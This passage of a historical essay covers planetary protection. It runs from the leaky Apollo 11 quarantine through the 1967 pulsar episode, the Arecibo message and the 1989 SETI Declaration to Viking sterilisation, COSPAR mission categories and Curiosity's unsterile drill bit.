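NASA had only a rough plan for a positive result. It would extend the quarantine, isolate the organism and try to develop defences. When reporters asked what would happen, Walter Kemmerer, the doctor in charge of quarantine planning, first joked that the response would be "panic". NASA wrote no detailed emergency procedures because it could imagine too many situations. In the worst case, armed guards would have sealed the laboratory and workers might have buried it under dirt and concrete. Technicians had to agree that they would not break out if quarantined and that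 their families would not claim their bodies.

One NASA guideline worked against the quarantine: "The preservation of human life should take precedence over the maintenance of quarantine." Staff were to break isolation if the capsule began to sink, a major fire broke out in the crew quarters, or an astronaut needed treatment that the laboratory could not provide. The rule was understandable, but a sudden, severe illness was also one of the most likely signs of a lunar infection, so the rule could have taken a patient out of quarantine when quarantine mattered most.

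### Failed rehearsals and a late certificate

The first full rehearsal in the laboratory, in late October 1968, went badly. The gloves technicians used to handle samples inside sealed cabinets failed repeatedly. That December, an inspection team reported 140 deficiencies and called the management "generally sloppy". The laboratory's manager, a physicist, thought quarantine was a waste of time and had almost stopped speaking to Kemmerer.

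A month-long rehearsal in March 1969 went no better. Every laboratory had at least one break in containment, and under real conditions the failures would have sent nearly everyone in the building into quarantine. On 7 April Sencer wrote to NASA's administrator that the regulators could not certify the laboratory without drastic changes, and listed 22 things to fix.

In a second letter that day, Sencer protested that the capsule would vent its air on the way down and that the crew would open it in the Pacific. The committee had accepted the ocean pickup in 1966 on the assumption that filters would clean the cabin air during the flight home, but the analysis had not seriously addressed loose dust. By the time members raised the problem of dust again in April 1968, NASA was committed to its mission plan. NASA also found that a filter for the escaping air would weigh 30 pounds and decided against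 one.

Wolf Vishniac, the microbiologist who represented the National Academy of Sciences, thought venting and opening the capsule made the rest of the quarantine pointless. He complained that Apollo's "irresistible progress is being used to brush aside the inconvenient restraints" that the committee considered essential. Sencer didn't want to be remembered as the man who stopped America from reaching the Moon by 1970. He accepted NASA's plan for the first landing, reasoning that the "theoretical risk" was tolerable if the crew cleaned the spacecraft rigorously. On 19 May, after NASA agreed to use the isolation garments, the committee approved the recovery procedures by telephone.

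John Hodge, who had led the December inspection, suggested testing the laboratory by releasing the organism that causes Q fever, an illness that incapacitates people for several days, to see whether it got out. NASA's managers objected, and even the regulators didn't want to risk making much of Houston ill. The 1964 conference had recommended trial runs with harmless microbes, but Carter reports that NASA used no live agents to test the laboratory's containment.

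The regulators settled for written assurances that the laboratory was ready. A team inspected it on 26–28 May and reported on 5 June. The people in charge of each area then signed certificates of readiness, but nobody went back to check that they had made the changes the report called for. After another rehearsal in June, technical staff thought the laboratory was as far from ready as it had been in March, but the acting director pronounced the exercise a success. The last certificate received its official signature less than 24 hours before Apollo 11 splashed down.

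### Splashdown and the breaches

Apollo 11 splashed down in the Pacific on 24 July 1969. Its crew put on isolation garments in the capsule, climbed into a raft and flew to the carrier *Hornet*, where President Nixon greeted them through the window of their trailer. Swimmers sprayed disinfectant and then sank the raft. The committee was satisfied that nobody had broken containment during the recovery, but the astronauts found salt water inside their garments, which suggests the garments leaked.

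In Houston, five technicians also found that they had been exposed to Moon dust while handling film from the mission (Felton, 2023, *After Returning From The Moon, The Apollo 11 Crew Quarantined*). Accounts differ on how many workers were quarantined. Carter mentions two breaks in containment that sent six workers into quarantine, and judges that the laboratory functioned well. The historian Dagomar Degroot counted 24 workers quarantined after exposure.

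Even 24 may be too low. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Quarantine of Apollo Lunar Samples* (2002) describes many breaches that staff never reported. Many staff, especially the physical scientists, were sure that the Moon was sterile and resented the inconvenience. Discipline also weakened because they knew that the capsule had already vented over the Pacific, which made strict security in Houston seem less worthwhile, even to people who had no part in that compromise.

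The tests found no dangerous organisms, and the committee released the crew on schedule on 11 August. More than three decades later, the council concluded that the quarantine programme "would have to be judged a failure". It said that any lethal microbes in the samples would have infected the Earth in both the Pacific and Houston.

### Degroot's argument about what officials knew

Degroot, an environmental historian at Georgetown University, used archival records in a 2023 paper in the history-of-science journal *Isis*. He agrees that containment would probably have failed, and also argues that officials misled the public. According to Degroot, they knew that lunar germs posed an unlikely but possibly existential threat and that the quarantine would probably not stop them, but told the public that NASA could protect the planet.

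According to the Deccan Herald's *Cosmic Luck*, a newspaper account of the paper, Degroot found that scientists at the 1964 conference considered quarantine both necessary and futile. They thought people would probably fail to contain a microscopic organism for ever, but might delay its escape until somebody developed a countermeasure. Degroot also cites a 1965 memo in which a NASA official accepted the duty to prevent contamination even if this added weight, expense or delay, but four years later NASA flew without the 30-pound filter.

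Inspection records in the archives also describe sealed cabinets and autoclaves (pressurised steam chambers used for sterilising) that cracked, leaked or flooded. Federal officials had warned for almost a year that the autoclaves urgently needed repair. Degroot writes that NASA ran out of time to prepare them, and that the failures after splashdown were "largely hidden from the public". He concludes that the protocol "looked like a success only because it was not needed".

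Sencer's letters and the 1968 inspection both support the claim that officials knew about serious faults, and together they make it very well supported. It is harder to establish that officials expected the whole system to fail. Sencer wrote that he found the risk at sea acceptable. Richard Johnston, the engineer NASA assigned to get the laboratory certified, told the committee that vacuuming and filtering would produce a clean spacecraft. Both men had reasons to want the launch to go ahead, but they may have believed what they said. The officials who doubted the plan were often not the ones who defended it.

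In late 1968, around the time of the failed rehearsal, NASA told reporters that the odds against contamination were tremendous and that it was taking every precaution. Most scientists agreed about the odds, but the claim about precautions was false because NASA had already rejected the exhaust filter as too heavy. A listener could reasonably have concluded from the two statements that containment would work if needed, and officials had little basis for promising that.

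Degroot sees a wider habit of neglecting unlikely catastrophes in favour of smaller, likelier problems, and he names climate change, nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence as other examples. Apollo fits the pattern. NASA spent millions of dollars guarding against this catastrophe, but later neglected it each time the quarantine interfered with the schedule or the crew's safety.

### The case for NASA's choices

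The people who resisted stricter rules were worried about a real danger to the astronauts. In 1961 the astronaut Gus Grissom nearly drowned when his capsule sank after splashdown. Deke Slayton, who directed flight crew operations in Houston, refused to have his astronauts hoisted aboard a ship inside a heavy capsule. He also argued that filtering the capsule's exhaust would make the cabin too hot and raise carbon dioxide to dangerous levels within ten to twelve minutes. The flight director Christopher Kraft thought a few scientists had frightened politicians into a quarantine that was "stupid, disgusting and politically mandatory".

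Even a tiny probability of harm could have justified sealing the capsule, because the possible loss was so large. If Mueller's first figure was right and a lunar organism would have killed all 3.6 billion people alive in 1969, a 1 in 100 million chance meant 36 expected deaths, twelve times the number of people in the capsule. With his second figure, and if only one harmful organism in a hundred could have killed everyone, the expected deaths fall to 0.036. Sealing the capsule would then have caused more expected deaths than it prevented if it raised the crew's risk of death by more than about 1.2 percentage points. These estimates ignore smaller outbreaks and assume that sealing would have worked perfectly. Nobody knew which set of numbers was closer to the truth, and NASA gave priority to the risk that its engineers had seen.

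The National Research Council is fairly generous to NASA on this point, noting that the agency had orders to land on the Moon within the decade and put the crew and the mission first, as those orders required. NASA also had very little time. It spent two years planning the laboratory, with quarantine included only in the second, then one year building it and two staffing it and training people.

NASA also learned a good deal from the effort, though more about preserving rocks than about containing germs. It began sending samples to outside scientists within weeks and, with some exceptions, kept the samples free of serious contamination. It learned about containment mostly from mistakes. Engineers had added a vacuum chamber with built-in gloves to keep the rocks in Moon-like conditions, but the chamber caused many of the worst failures and didn't particularly benefit the samples. The council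 advised the planners of a future laboratory for Mars samples to keep the design simple and to make sure that the staff understood and believed in the quarantine.

### What a harmless outcome can show

Nobody fell ill from a lunar microbe, but that says almost nothing about the laboratory. Let *m* be the chance that a mission brings back a harmful organism, and *c* the chance that the quarantine contains it. The chance of a harmless outcome is then:

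1 − *m*(1 − *c*)

If *m* is 1 in 100 million, a perfect quarantine gives a harmless outcome every time, and a useless one gives it 99,999,999 times in 100 million. Someone who thought before the flight that the quarantine was as likely to be useless as perfect should have thought much the same afterwards. Now that scientists know the Moon is sterile, *m* is zero and the outcome is no evidence about *c*.

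Better evidence comes from events that would have happened with or without lunar life. Gloves tore in rehearsal, and salt water got into the isolation garments. Moon dust was especially useful as an accidental tracer, because a microbe clinging to the dust could have reached a technician's skin wherever the dust did. These observations can measure parts of *c* even when *m* is zero, and most of them suggest that containment was poor. They cannot give a precise figure because nobody knows how a lunar organism would have spread or whether it could have survived in seawater.

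The harmless outcome does not prove Kraft right either. Even supporters of quarantine expected the Moon to be lifeless, so confirming this did not show that the precautions were foolish. Whether they were worth the money depends on what people could reasonably have believed beforehand and whether the laboratory could have provided the intended protection. Rehearsals before the launch gave reason to doubt that it could.

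### How the quarantine ended

The rules loosened quickly, and when the Apollo 12 crew returned in November 1969, they wore ordinary flight suits and respirators instead of the isolation garments. In January 1970, according to a National Academies timeline, the interagency committee favoured ending crew quarantine but wanted to continue biological tests and containment of the samples, partly to keep the rocks clean. The Space Science Board reviewed the policy a month later and found no reason to end the quarantine. NASA kept it for Apollo 14 in early 1971, and the decision to end it came that May.

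By the time the quarantine ended, three crews had walked on the Moon and gone through it without harm. That record alone was weak evidence, because three missions without harm give 95% confidence only that the risk per mission is below about 63%. The stronger reason to end the quarantine was that tests of the lunar samples had found no harmful organisms.

The laboratory found living bacteria only once. The Apollo 12 astronauts brought back a camera from Surveyor 3, a robotic lander that had been on the Moon since 1967, and technicians grew an ordinary Earth species from inside its housing. Carter reports that the explanation accepted at the time was that somebody had breathed on the camera's insulation before launch and the bacteria had survived on the Moon. But the building had so many leaks that the technicians may have introduced the bacteria themselves. Even with a familiar organism,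 they could not be sure whether it had been to the Moon. The crew that landed on the Moon in July 1971 was not quarantined on its return.

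## 1967–1989: From the pulsar signal to the first SETI declaration

### Regular pulses at Cambridge

In 1967, radio astronomers at Cambridge picked up an oddly regular signal, and for about three weeks some of them seriously considered that it came from another civilisation. Unlike the officials who planned the Apollo quarantine, they did not have years to argue over rules. Alan Penny's *The SETI Episode in the 1967 Discovery of Pulsars* (2013) reconstructs the episode from letters, lectures and the memories of people who were there.

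Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student, ran a new radio telescope that her supervisor, Antony Hewish, had designed to find quasars, which are very distant and bright radio sources. In August 1967 she noticed some "scruff" on the paper charts. It came back whenever the telescope faced the same part of the sky, which suggested a distant source rather than interference. On about 28 November a faster recorder showed that the scruff was a series of short pulses 1.3 seconds apart, a pattern no known object produced. Colleagues had already nicknamed the source "little green men", mostly as a joke.

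In December Hewish began to take the joke seriously. John Pilkington, another member of the group, found that the signal kept to a narrow band of frequencies that swept downwards, much as a military radar does. Hewish mentioned the source over lunch to the geophysicist Edward Bullard, who said that narrow-band signals probably came from intelligent beings. Aliens would presumably live on a planet, which would move towards us and then away as it orbited. If the planet moved at the Earth's orbital speed of 30 kilometres a second, the interval between pulses would shorten and lengthen by up to one part in 10,000. To test for this, Hewish timed the pulses from 11 December to 5 January, and he found no such drift.

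On 21 December, Hewish discussed with Martin Ryle, who led the group, what to do if the signal turned out to be artificial. Hewish recalled that they thought of telling the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and letting it handle the news. He also recalled Ryle suggesting, half in jest, that they burn the records. Ryle feared that once people knew where the aliens were, somebody would send them a message and invite an invasion.

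Bell walked in on the meeting and went home annoyed that a possible alien signal was disrupting her doctoral work. That evening she found a second source in another part of the sky. Two civilisations were unlikely to have chosen the same odd frequency at the same time. Another colleague, Peter Scheuer, showed that thin gas between the stars could produce the frequency sweep, and the group dropped the idea of aliens in the first week of January. Hewish then settled on neutron stars, the tiny, dense remnants of dead stars, as the explanation.

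The group announced the discovery at a seminar on 20 February 1968, twelve weeks after seeing the pulses. Until then it had told almost nobody. Malcolm Longair, who worked in the office next to Hewish's, first heard of the source at the seminar.

Bell, now Bell Burnell, disputes much of this account. She told Penny that the talk of aliens was always a joke, that the December meeting was only about how to publish, and that she remembers no discussion of secrecy. But on 9 February 1968, before the press knew anything, Ryle wrote to the Astronomer Royal that intelligent beings were one of two plausible explanations, though they could "perhaps be discounted". That letter is good evidence that the senior men had considered the possibility. The evidence that Ryle meant to burn anything is weaker, because it rests on Hewish's recollection four decades later and a remark in a talk Ryle gave in 1971.

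Penny thinks the group behaved almost as though it were following the later SETI rules, since it ruled out human interference, checked with a second aerial and announced nothing early. It did not ask another group to confirm the signal, partly because the Cambridge astronomers got on badly with some of their rivals and didn't want anyone to exploit years of their work, which later brought Hewish a share of a Nobel Prize. Penny also concedes that the group's reasons for ruling out aliens were not conclusive, because a civilisation could put a transmitter far from any star. The group could keep quiet because only a few people knew and a natural explanation turned up quickly. Neither Hewish nor Ryle had worked out what to do if no natural explanation was found.

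### The Arecibo message and Ryle's protest

Seven years later somebody did transmit, as Ryle had feared, though no detection had prompted it. On 16 November 1974 the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico sent a message towards M13, a star cluster thousands of light years away. *The Arecibo message of November, 1974*, a paper by the telescope's staff, describes the message as a picture made of 1,679 bits, showing a counting scheme, the chemistry of DNA, a human figure, the solar system and the telescope. Because 1,679 is the product of two primes, 23 and 73, there are only two ways to arrange the bits in a rectangle with more than one row and more than one column.

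The observatory sent the message at a ceremony marking an upgrade, in front of 200 to 250 guests, according to Scientific American's *Reflecting on the Arecibo Message*. About four people, led by the American astronomer Frank Drake, had composed it (Hatfield and Trueblood, 2020, *SETI and Democracy*). Nobody expected a reply. Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*, judge that the message was probably too brief to have a realistic chance of being detected.

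Ryle wrote to Drake that it was "very hazardous to reveal our existence and location to the Galaxy", since any creatures out there might be "malevolent - or hungry". Drake replied that it was too late to worry about giving ourselves away, according to the online encyclopedia daviddarling.info. If Drake was right, the message added little danger, but the question of who had the right to send it remained. Ryle raised it in a 1977 letter, calling it wrong for scientists in one country to plan such signals without "a proper international discussion".

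According to several accounts, Ryle asked the International Astronomical Union (IAU), the world body for astronomers, to condemn the practice. Penny found no such letter in Ryle's papers or the union's archives. He did find a private letter from August 1976 by Bernard Lovell of the Jodrell Bank observatory, who wrote on behalf of several colleagues, apparently including Ryle. Lovell asked whether the union should alert governments and start a wider discussion. The union consulted Drake, who had an interest in the matter because he had sent the message, and decided that it need not act. No rule had forbidden the transmission, and the union was the only body that anyone asked to consider writing one.

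### The drafting

Michael Michaud, an American diplomat, had also responded to the Arecibo message by calling for a public discussion of the risks and benefits of contact. He later became the main drafter of the SETI Declaration. *New SETI Protocols* (Cooper and Hanks, 2025) traces the text to 1985, when Allan Goodman of Georgetown University proposed a four-step code of conduct that included public reporting, international consultation and diplomatic immunity for any aliens who visited. John Billingham, a physician who ran NASA's SETI work and chaired the IAA's SETI Committee, called a special meeting on the subject at a space congress in Brighton in 1987. Michaud then combined the proposals into one text, which omitted diplomatic immunity.

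Billingham recalled in NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2015) that the committee also worked with space lawyers, because a detection would concern every nation. Michaud and Jill Tarter, the astronomer who led the science of NASA's search, edited a special journal issue on the protocol. The drafters presented their text at a conference in Toronto in October 1988, and the IAA endorsed it in April 1989.

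They had reason to hurry, because NASA was building equipment for a search far larger than any before it, due to start in October 1992. The field was also politically weak, and one widely publicised false claim could have finished it. Senator William Proxmire had mocked NASA's SETI programme with a "Golden Fleece" award for wasteful spending in 1978, and three years later he had its funding for 1982 removed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Averting `E.T.' Fraud*, published in May 1989, presented the guidelines mainly as protection against fraud, error and publicity-seekers who might embarrass "the whole SETI enterprise".

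### What each principle was meant to prevent

The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989) lists nine principles, roughly in the order a discoverer would need them. The drafters explained in the preamble why they insisted on checking, but they left most of their other reasons unstated, though some are clear from what they wrote elsewhere.

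Principle 1 calls for verification before any public announcement, to guard against false alarms. Radar and other human transmissions had already fooled searchers. Suppose a telescope picks up 1,000 strange signals, one of them real, and its staff can rule out 99% of the false ones. About ten false signals would remain along with the real one, so if astronomers announced them all, about ten of the eleven announcements would be wrong. If a second observatory independently ruled out 99% of the remaining false signals, the expected number would fall to 0.1. The second check helps much less if both observatories make the same mistake, for example because both can see the same satellite.

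Principle 2 says the discoverer should tell the other parties to the Declaration before telling the public, and that none of them should make a public announcement until they know whether the evidence is credible. Telling the other parties first lets other observatories check the signal and watch it around the clock, which a single telescope can't do because it loses sight of the source as the Earth turns. The Cambridge group had skipped this step. The discoverer should also inform "relevant national authorities", so a government might hear of the signal before the public does.

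Principle 3 guarded against one country or laboratory keeping the discovery to itself. Once the evidence looks credible, the discoverer should alert astronomers everywhere through the IAU's telegram service and inform the Secretary-General of the United Nations and seven specialist bodies, including COSPAR. The drafters cited Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, which obliges states to report the results of their space activities "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". The Scottish law professor Francis Lyall (1997) wrote in *SETI and International Space Law* that any competent lawyer could use that phrase to justify almost any secrecy.

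Principle 4 calls for a prompt and open public announcement of a confirmed detection, to guard against its suppression. Michaud (1998), in *Policy Issues on Communication with ETI*, worried that a private organisation might treat a signal as its own property, or that politicians might refuse to share it with other nations. The discoverer keeps the privilege of announcing first, and so has less to lose by telling rivals early, which the Cambridge astronomers had been unwilling to do.

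Under Principles 5 and 6, discoverers should share the data needed for confirmation and store all the evidence permanently. Some candidate signals appear once and never return, and without good records nobody could later tell a discovery from a mistake or a hoax. Records can easily disappear. A researcher who studied the pulsar episode in the 1970s found that notes and logbooks held little information or had been lost.

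Principle 7 is to seek international protection for the signal's frequency, so that human transmitters don't drown it out. SETI had little protection of its own. Lyall found SETI mentioned only in a footnote to the international radio regulations, which named three frequency ranges where some countries were searching. The regulations banned all transmissions in only a small part of those ranges, from 1,400 to 1,427 megahertz.

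Under Principle 8, nobody should reply to a signal until "appropriate international consultations" have taken place. This was meant to stop one person or group from speaking for the whole planet. Michaud called the existing practice of leaving the decision to individuals and their employers "a recipe for confusion". Waiting would do little harm, because a message takes years to reach even the nearest star. But the principle covers only replies, so the Declaration would not have prevented the Arecibo message, which answered no signal.

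Principle 9 addresses the risk of having to improvise after a detection. It gives the IAA's SETI Committee the job of reviewing the procedures and keeping a list of experts willing to serve on an international committee that would analyse the evidence and advise on what to tell the public.

The demand for openness makes the ban on replies harder to keep. Other astronomers need a signal's position and frequency to confirm it, and anyone with a big enough transmitter could use them to reply. Ryle had seen this problem in 1967 and proposed saying nothing. The drafters instead chose openness and relied on restraint to prevent replies. Michaud thought the risk tolerable because few people had access to transmitters that could reach the stars.

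### Who endorsed it and who could sign

Six international bodies endorsed the Declaration: the IAA itself, the International Institute of Space Law, the International Astronautical Federation, the IAU, COSPAR and the radio astronomy commission of the International Scientific Radio Union. The wording they approved varied. The version accepted by an IAU commission, which Tarter printed in *Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence by Radio Observations*, has a shorter principle on frequencies and a slightly different list of bodies to inform.

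The Declaration is written in the name of the "institutions and individuals participating in the search". In 1992 the International Academy of Astronautics (IAA) asked every organisation running a radio search to endorse it, and by 1997 all the significant American efforts except one had done so. An organisation could join by a vote of its board, as the SETI League, a membership society, did in August 1997, according to an IAA reprint of the text (2011). Governments could not sign as states, but a government agency that searched for signals could take part.

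Some of the 1989 declaration's wording comes from treaties. Those who join are "parties", and the IAA is the "Depository" that circulates a list of them each year. Michaud said plainly that this wording did not make the declaration law and that following it was "entirely voluntary". The 2026 version has no parties.

There is no sanction for breaking the rules because the IAA had none to offer, and it is hard to think of a useful one. A reprimand would deter few astronomers who had just found aliens. Lyall asked whether anyone would really sue, fine or imprison the discoverer when the world would have far more important things to consider.

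A discoverer still has selfish reasons to follow some of the principles. An astronomer who announces a signal that nobody else can find will look foolish, so it is in their interest to check it first. They have much less selfish reason to avoid leaking the news or sending a reply. The physicist Paul Davies, who chaired the IAA's group on handling a detection, thought SETI researchers would probably follow the procedure. But he warned that nothing could stop an astronomer who found a signal by chance from going straight to the press (Centauri Dreams, *SETI: Handling a Detection*, 2010). The Cambridge group had not been looking for aliens either, and a similar group in 1990 might never have heard of the Declaration.

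### A voluntary text or a treaty

The SETI profession was small enough for a voluntary agreement to reach most of its members. In the NASA history, Billingham counts 61 searches worldwide by the early 1990s. The same names recur throughout Tarter's list of searches since 1960, and many of the projects lasted less than a hundred hours. People who met at the same conferences and needed one another's telescopes could agree on a short text without asking their governments.

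A treaty would have needed governments to sponsor, negotiate and ratify it, and SETI's drafters were asking for attention to an event that might never happen. States began signing the Outer Space Treaty within a year of President Johnson's proposal, but the superpowers had their own strong reasons to want it. The Moon Agreement of 1979, by contrast, had only nine ratifications after eighteen years, none from a leading space power.

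They discussed the choice at a meeting of scientists and lawyers in 1997. Donald Tarter's *Summary of Discussions* (1998) records that Billingham asked whether the Declaration could eventually become a treaty. The astronomer Luboš Perek wanted to start the process. Michaud advised against it, saying people would see a treaty as overregulation, and the space lawyer Vladimir Kopal agreed with him.

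Lyall at first saw no point in making the principles law, but he changed his mind. He proposed a treaty under which states would write the detection rules into licences for SETI projects. He argued that most scientists would behave well anyway, but that a few on the margin might obey a legal requirement even if they would ignore a private agreement among colleagues. He admitted that no law would stop a "rogue elephant". He also doubted that states would ratify such a treaty, and suggested a United Nations resolution as a fallback.

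Lyall preferred a non-binding agreement on replies because he thought states would not give up their freedom to act. Yet governments could enforce rules on replies more easily than rules on listening. They already assign frequencies to transmitters and could attach conditions to the licences, whereas anyone with a suitable telescope can listen without using up a frequency.

Centauri Dreams' *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik* (2020) makes a later argument for a treaty, warning that great powers might fight to monopolise contact with aliens. It calls the existing protocol a very small first step towards binding rules. Wright and colleagues reply that a monopoly would be very hard to achieve, because the signal would have to be intelligible and rich in usable science, yet weak enough that only a few giant telescopes could receive it. They recommend sharing data and developing the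 voluntary protocols further. They are probably right that a monopoly is unlikely, but a government could start a conflict just because it believed one was possible, and the Declaration does not bind governments.

If the 1989 text had not been voluntary, there would probably have been no text at all. The drafters got quick agreement partly by leaving the hardest question open. They did not define "appropriate international consultations", and they deferred the procedures to "a separate agreement, declaration or arrangement". The IAA drafted one in 1995, but by late 1997 no government had agreed to put it before the United Nations.

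## 1970–2019: Mars landers, mission categories and two breaches

### Sterilising Viking

The SETI Declaration covers an event that might never happen, but planetary protection rules applied to every mission to Mars. Engineers followed them most strictly on Viking, two orbiters and two landers that NASA launched in 1975 and that reached Mars the next summer.

The Viking landers were going to look for life, so their builders had their own reason to keep them clean. A few microbes from Earth could have triggered the biology instruments and produced a false detection of life. The mission director, Tom Young, told an interviewer that it "probably didn't hurt" that the scientists and the quarantine officials wanted much the same thing. The biology team set itself a stricter limit than the rules did, requiring the chance that Earth organisms would contaminate its experiments to be below one in a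 million.

Each lander had about 61,000 parts, according to Meltzer. From the mid-1960s JPL tested more than 40,000 parts of 262 types to find ones that could survive heating in an oven. Some solders turned brittle, thick protective coatings swelled and broke the components under them, and silver-zinc batteries leaked. Engineers switched to heavier nickel-cadmium batteries and designed a tape recorder made almost entirely of metal, including the tape.

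Suppliers heated many components before delivery. Each round of heating killed some microbes, so the last one could be gentler. The main contractor, Martin Marietta, assembled the landers in clean rooms in Denver. Technicians swabbed 250 places on a lander for each full microbe count, and took about 7,000 surface samples from the landers, orbiters and their covers. NASA hired a separate company, Bionetics, to check the contractor's work.

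At the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, staff sealed each lander inside a bioshield, a cover of coated fibreglass 0.13 millimetres thick, and heated it in a chamber filled mostly with nitrogen. They also pumped hot gas through the interior so that the outer parts would not bake for far too long while the inside warmed up. NASA required 111.7°C for 30 hours, counted from when the coldest contaminated spot reached that temperature. Including warming and cooling, one lander spent more than 43 hours in the chamber and the other almost 50.

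The temperature was a compromise between the biologists and the electronics engineers. Killing a given share of the microbes takes about ten times as long at 104°C as at 125°C. At that rate, 30 hours at 111.7°C kills about the same share as 7 hours at 125°C or 70 hours at 104°C.

COSPAR's later rules put the number of spores on Viking's surfaces at 300,000 before the final heating and 30 afterwards. Technicians counted spores before they closed the bioshield, but the figure of 30 is calculated by assuming that the heat killed at least 9,999 in every 10,000. Nobody could swab the lander after the heating without opening the shield and having to sterilise the lander again.

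One later check took place on Mars, where the biology instruments found no trace of contamination before taking in any soil. NASA took this to mean that sterilisation had worked, at least for the biology package. That package had already spent 54 hours at 120°C before it was installed, so the result is weaker evidence that the rest of the lander was sterile.

### What sterilisation cost

The mission cost about $1 billion, including $59 million for the biology package and $41 million for the gas chromatograph mass spectrometer, which looked for organic chemicals. Sterilisation is much harder to price because it affected the choice and testing of thousands of parts. Bionetics' $1 million contract to run the quarantine and counting facility was only a small part of its cost.

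*Towards the Development of a National Planetary Protection Policy* (Locke, Cavanaugh and colleagues, 2019), a review for the White House, cites estimates that planetary protection takes between 3% and 14% of a Mars project's budget, or $30 million to $140 million for a $1 billion mission. It concludes that the real cost may be unknowable. Planetary protection for Viking may have cost more than for most missions because NASA baked the entire lander.

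Heat also limited the science. The biologists wanted to offer Martian organisms glucose, which most known organisms can eat, but it would have broken down in the oven. They also dropped an experiment that needed a heat-sensitive enzyme. During the final heating, the first lander's mass spectrometer developed a leak. Replacing it meant opening the bioshield and heating the lander again, which might have made it miss its launch window, so NASA left the leak alone. The first lander could not make its most sensitive measurements, but the second lander made similar ones.

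The second lander's instrument eventually failed too. The engineer in charge of it suspected that heat had weakened its insulation, though nobody proved this. But the search for heat-resistant parts also produced very reliable spacecraft, and both landers worked for a long time.

### How the results weakened the case for sterilisation

Both Viking landers found strongly oxidising chemicals in the soil and detected no organic compounds. The project's scientists concluded that no Earth organism could grow in the top 6 centimetres of ground anywhere between the polar caps. They thought the ground below that was too cold for growth. They estimated a maximum temperature of −50°C at a depth of 24 centimetres, 35 degrees below the lowest temperature at which anyone had confirmed growth on Earth.

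In 1978 a Space Science Board study concluded that landers making a first exploration of these regions did not need a final heat treatment. It also advised against dropping or degrading a useful experiment for the sake of unnecessary sterilisation. Ben Clark, a scientist at the aerospace company Lockheed Martin, later explained that the exemption did not cover missions designed to search for life, which would still need Viking's treatment.

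Findings from the cleanest spacecraft yet sent to Mars became the main argument for cleaning later ones less strictly. The evidence was good for the landing sites, but the landers had sampled only a few square metres of the planet, and NASA had chosen the sites largely because they were safe to land on. The scientists applied their findings to other regions because they reasoned that atmospheric chemistry would have spread the oxidants widely, and because infrared maps showed no warm spots. They admitted that they might have missed small oases.

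Biologists have since found microbes living in permafrost and inside rocks in Antarctica's dry valleys, which makes it easier to imagine life in sheltered places on Mars. In Science Friday's radio interview *Mars Rover May Be Contaminated with Earth Microbes* (2012), Catharine Conley, NASA's planetary protection officer from 2006 to 2018, said that people lost interest in Mars after Viking because they decided it probably had no life, and later became interested again.

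### From probabilities to categories

Viking was also the last big test of the contamination formula, which still depended on a guess about how likely Earth microbes were to grow on Mars. Meltzer reports a 1970 Space Science Board estimate of 3 in a billion, far below the 1 in 10,000 that the board recommended using that year. NASA chose 1 in a million for Viking.

Nobody knew how many missions would fly, either. If only 20 flew instead of the 100 or so that COSPAR had assumed, each could take five times the risk without exceeding the overall limit.

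In the early 1980s, NASA reviewed the policy and proposed sorting missions by their destination and what they would do there. Supporters argued that most missions needed no precautions because a decade of exploration had found no life on other planets. Harris dates NASA's adoption of the scheme to 1982 and COSPAR's to 1984.

| Category | Missions | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to a body of no direct interest for the origin of life, such as Jupiter's moon Io | None |
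| II | Any mission to a body of interest where contamination has only a remote chance of spoiling later research, such as Venus or the Moon | A short plan and reports, including where the spacecraft ended up |
| III | Flybys and orbiters of Mars, Europa and Enceladus | Fuller documents, clean-room assembly and limits on the chance of an accidental crash |
| IV | Landers and probes sent to the same three worlds | Microbe counts, cleaning and, for some missions, partial or full sterilisation |
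| V | Any mission that returns to Earth | Containment and testing of samples if the body might harbour life; otherwise only the rules for the outward trip |

COSPAR later split Category IV for Mars. A lander that does not look for living organisms falls into Category IVa and may carry at most 300,000 spores on its surfaces, with an average of no more than 300 per square metre. A lander that does falls into Category IVb and has a limit of 30 spores, which can apply either to the whole lander or only to the equipment that collects and analyses samples.

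In 2002 COSPAR added "special regions", places on Mars where Earth organisms might multiply, chiefly because they may have liquid water. Missions to these regions belong to Category IVc and are also limited to 30 spores. If a rover lands elsewhere and then drives or drills into a special region, the mission need only sterilise the parts that will touch that region.

The rules still included some probabilities. The original Category III allowed at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flyby spacecraft would hit the planet by accident, and at most a 1 in 100,000 chance that the rocket that launched it would. Engineers can calculate a trajectory far better than they can predict how a bacterium will fare on Mars. The new limits for landers were likewise based on something a technician could count.

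The disadvantage was that the spore count no longer came with an estimate of the risk of contaminating Mars. The limit of 300,000 spores is based on how clean Viking was before heat sterilization, not on an acceptable chance of contamination, so a mission that meets it may be much safer than necessary or not safe enough.

### Who has to tell whom

The requirement to clean a spacecraft starts with the state's duty under the Outer Space Treaty. For an American government mission, NASA's planetary protection officer works with the mission's managers to assign its category, and the project team and its contractors do the cleaning. For a private mission, the state applies the requirement to the operator through the launch licence and the payload review. The operator must then control what its customers put aboard.

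Harris notes that even a private mission using NASA resources need only make "reasonable efforts" to follow COSPAR's policy or the measures NASA would itself take. Locke and colleagues found that NASA had no legal mandate to make companies comply.

People higher in this chain depend on those lower down for information, because an officer cannot object to a change that no one has reported. Both of the breaches described below began when someone near the bottom changed the hardware without telling the people above.

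### The Curiosity drill bits, 2011

NASA launched the Curiosity rover to Mars on 26 November 2011 to study whether the planet had ever been habitable. The rover was not built to detect living organisms, so its team had less reason than Viking's to worry about a few stray microbes.

When NASA first proposed the mission in 2004, it chose a category that would let the rover explore places with ice or water. The plan therefore required sterile wheels and drill bits. Technicians were to seal the sterilised bits in a box, and the rover's arm would take them out one by one on Mars.

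About six months before launch, engineers opened the box and mounted one bit in the drill. They feared that a rough landing might damage the mechanism that loaded the bits and leave the rover with a drill it could not use. Project staff also tested all the bits for organic contamination, according to Scientific American's *NASA's Mars Rover Curiosity Had Planetary Protection Slipup*. They worked in a very clean room, but the bits were no longer sterile. The project made the decision internally, and press accounts do not name the person responsible.

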